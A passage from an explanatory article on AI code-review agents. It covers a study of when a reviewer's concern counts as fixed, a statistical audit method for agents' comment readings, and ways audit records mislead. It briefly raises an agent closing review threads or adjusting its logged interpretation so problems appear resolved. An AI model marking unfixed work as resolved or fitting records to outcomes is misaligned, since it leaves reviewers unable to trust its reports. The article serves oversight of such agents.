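Alenezi (2026), in *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution*, argues that applying an edit, closing a thread and repairing the problem are three different outcomes. In one example, a reviewer points out that a function accepts a quantity of −3, although it should reject zero and every negative number. The code then goes through four versions:

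1. Someone reformats the line. The function still accepts −3, but the comment now counts as outdated because the line under it has changed.
2. The author blocks negative numbers but not zero. The reviewer's example now passes.
3. The author moves the check to a helper that also rejects zero. The problem is gone.
4. Someone edits the helper, and the function accepts zero again.

Alenezi built 441 histories of this kind from 12 small Python programs. Six or seven hidden checks established whether the problem was present in each version. Alenezi then compared several ways of deciding that it was fixed:

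| Basis for calling the problem fixed | Present problems wrongly called fixed | Returning problems caught |
|---|---|---|
| The commented line changed | 73% | 5% |
| The reviewer's example passed once | 48% | 0% |
| The reviewer's example passes, with reruns when relevant code changes | 37% | 45% |
| Three checks passed once | 30% | 0% |
| Three checks pass, with reruns when relevant code changes | 11% | 80% |

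The first method resembles a GitLab option, described in *Add setting to resolve outdated diff comments on push*, that closes threads automatically when a push makes them outdated. Copilot closes its own comments, but only when it judges that a later commit has addressed the feedback, according to GitHub's *Auto-resolution and analysis updates in Copilot code review* (2026). Alenezi notes that GitHub hasn't published how Copilot makes that judgment.

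Alenezi wrote the histories, included many cosmetic edits, and designed the partial fixes to pass the reviewer's example. The experiment therefore shows how each method can fail, but not how often it does in practice, so the 73% is not an estimate of how often threads on GitHub or GitLab close too early. The experiment also covers only problems that a test can detect, which excludes the module comment.

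The last method's 11% error rate depends on good checks, which Alenezi sampled from the hidden ones. When an AI agent wrote three checks from only the comment and the original code, the error rate was 13%, with a 95% interval from 0% to 26%. A second AI agent independently wrote a definition of a full fix for each problem. The new and original definitions gave different results on 92 of 1,284 assessments, mostly where the comment left the reviewer's intention unclear. The reviewer can settle those cases, but more tests won't.

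Alenezi proposes that a tool should "resolve with a receipt," recording which version it assessed, what checks or reasoning it used, and what code the result depended on. If that code changes, the thread should reopen until someone repeats the check. Rerunning checks only in those cases gave the same answers as rerunning them after every change, with 34% fewer test runs. The bookkeeping made the process slower overall because these tests took microseconds, but Alenezi estimates that the method would save time for tests that take more than about 0.4 milliseconds.

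An agent can get much of this benefit by adding its new test to the project's test suite, which most teams run after every push. For the empty cart, it could also test what happens when a shopper removes the last item, since the reviewer's example may not cover every way to trigger the fault.

### Setting thresholds from the team's records

A careful reply helps the reviewer catch one misreading. To find out how often the agent misreads comments, a team needs a log. This is an example entry:

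| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Comment | "This crashes when the cart is empty," from a human reviewer |
| Kind | Defect; wants a change |
| Reading | Return a discount of zero for an empty cart |
| Confidence | 95% |
| Action | Edited without asking, commit 4f2a9c1 |
| Agent | Model name and version of its instructions |
| Outcome | Misreading: the reviewer wanted the checkout to refuse empty carts |
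| Time lost | 15 minutes |

The agent should record how it interprets a comment before anyone responds, so that it can't adjust the entry to fit the outcome. It should do this even when it decides to ask, because the answer then shows whether its best interpretation was right. A team that logs only edits would never learn that its agent asks too often.

The outcome field has to record whether a correction was made because the agent misread the comment. A reviewer may also revert an edit because the agent understood the request but wrote faulty code, or because the reviewer changed their mind. The reasons GitHub offers for closing a Copilot review comment don't show whether an agent responding to it understood it.

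The team can then audit the log:

1. Choose the number of entries to check in advance. A team that recalculates after every entry and stops at the first good result will approve too many agents.
2. Draw that number at random from one kind of comment, such as defects, including edits that nobody replied to.
3. Show each reviewer the agent's reading and edit, and ask whether they match what the reviewer meant. This should happen within a few days, while the reviewer still remembers.
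4. Calculate the share of correct readings and a 95% interval, the range of true rates that fit the sample reasonably well.
5. Compare the interval with the ask-or-act threshold. If the whole interval is above the threshold, the agent may act without asking. If the whole interval is below, the agent should ask. Otherwise the audit hasn't settled the matter.

For a share x of correct readings among n audited entries, one standard formula, the Wilson interval, is:

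(x + 1.92/n ± 1.96 × √(x(1 − x)/n + 0.96/n²)) / (1 + 3.84/n)

The threshold for defects is 0.917 if a question takes five minutes and a misreading wastes an hour. Two audits that find the same rate of misreadings can lead to different conclusions:

| Audited defect fixes | Misreadings | Correct readings | 95% interval | Meets 0.917? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 | 96% | 0.90 to 0.98 | Unsettled |
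| 400 | 16 | 96% | 0.94 to 0.98 | Yes |

At this rate of misreadings, about 160 audited fixes would be enough to bring the lower end of the interval above 0.917.

If the result is unsettled, a team that trusts its estimate that a wrong fix loses an hour could let the agent continue while the team audits more fixes. If the true rate is 0.90, acting without asking loses an average of six minutes per comment, one more than asking. If it is 0.98, acting loses 1.2 minutes, nearly four fewer than asking.

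At one minute per entry, auditing 400 entries takes almost seven hours. If the agent reads 96% of defect comments correctly, acting without asking saves 2.6 minutes per comment, so it takes about 154 comments to make up the audit time. A small team that receives ten defect comments a month would need more than a year to reach that number, and may prefer that the agent keep asking.

The team can use the time column to correct the threshold, and should include misreadings that only the audit uncovered. If misreadings waste 30 minutes instead of 60, the threshold falls to 0.833, and even the audit of 100 fixes meets it.

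### Records that mislead

Counting silence as approval inflates the agent's measured accuracy. Suppose the agent makes 100 edits and reviewers check only 40 of them, correcting four. Treating the other 60 as correct gives an accuracy of 96%, but the agent read the comment correctly in only 90% of the checked edits, with a 95% confidence interval of 77% to 96%.

*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found no recorded review on 61.4% of 33,596 agent-written pull requests in popular repositories. Some maintainers may have looked without leaving a comment, as the study points out, but a log doesn't show which ones did. An approval should count as a human check only if a person gave it.

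Reviewers may also stop checking because the agent is usually right. Corrections then become rarer, and the agent appears to improve when it hasn't. An audit can detect this by counting how many misreadings the reviewers had already caught. If they had caught 12 of 16 in one audit and 8 of 16 in the next, they are probably paying less attention.

Misreadings also waste more time on average when reviewers overlook more of them. If a caught misreading wastes 15 minutes and an overlooked one wastes 60, the threshold for acting without asking rises from 0.81 to 0.87 as the overlooked share grows from a quarter to a half. The agent should therefore ask more often as this share grows, even though its record seems to justify asking less.

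Auditing only easy comments hides the misreadings that matter most. Suppose 300 of the 400 defect fixes had an obvious repair, and the agent misread three of those comments. The other 100 had several possible repairs, and the agent misread 13. An audit of the first group alone would find 99% correct. An audit of all 400 would find 16 misreadings, few enough for the team to approve the agent for all defects, even though the agent read only 87% of the harder comments correctly. The team should set separate rules for the two groups if the agent can tell them apart before it acts.

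A new model can make the whole record out of date. In the first ten days of September 2026, GitHub added two models to Copilot and retired another. Copilot's automated reviewer can also switch models when the preferred one is unavailable. A team that audits 20 fixes a week needs 20 weeks to reach 400, and by then it may have mixed results from several models. Zhong and colleagues couldn't separate versions of the same agent because GitHub's review comments don't include the version, so the team has to log it when the agent acts.

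The old entries are still useful after a change of model, because they record what reviewers meant. The team can test the new model on the same comments, with the later replies hidden. If the new model does worse on any kind of comment, the agent should go back to asking about that kind. Otherwise, the team can keep the existing rules for now and start a new live audit, since the new model may behave differently on current work.
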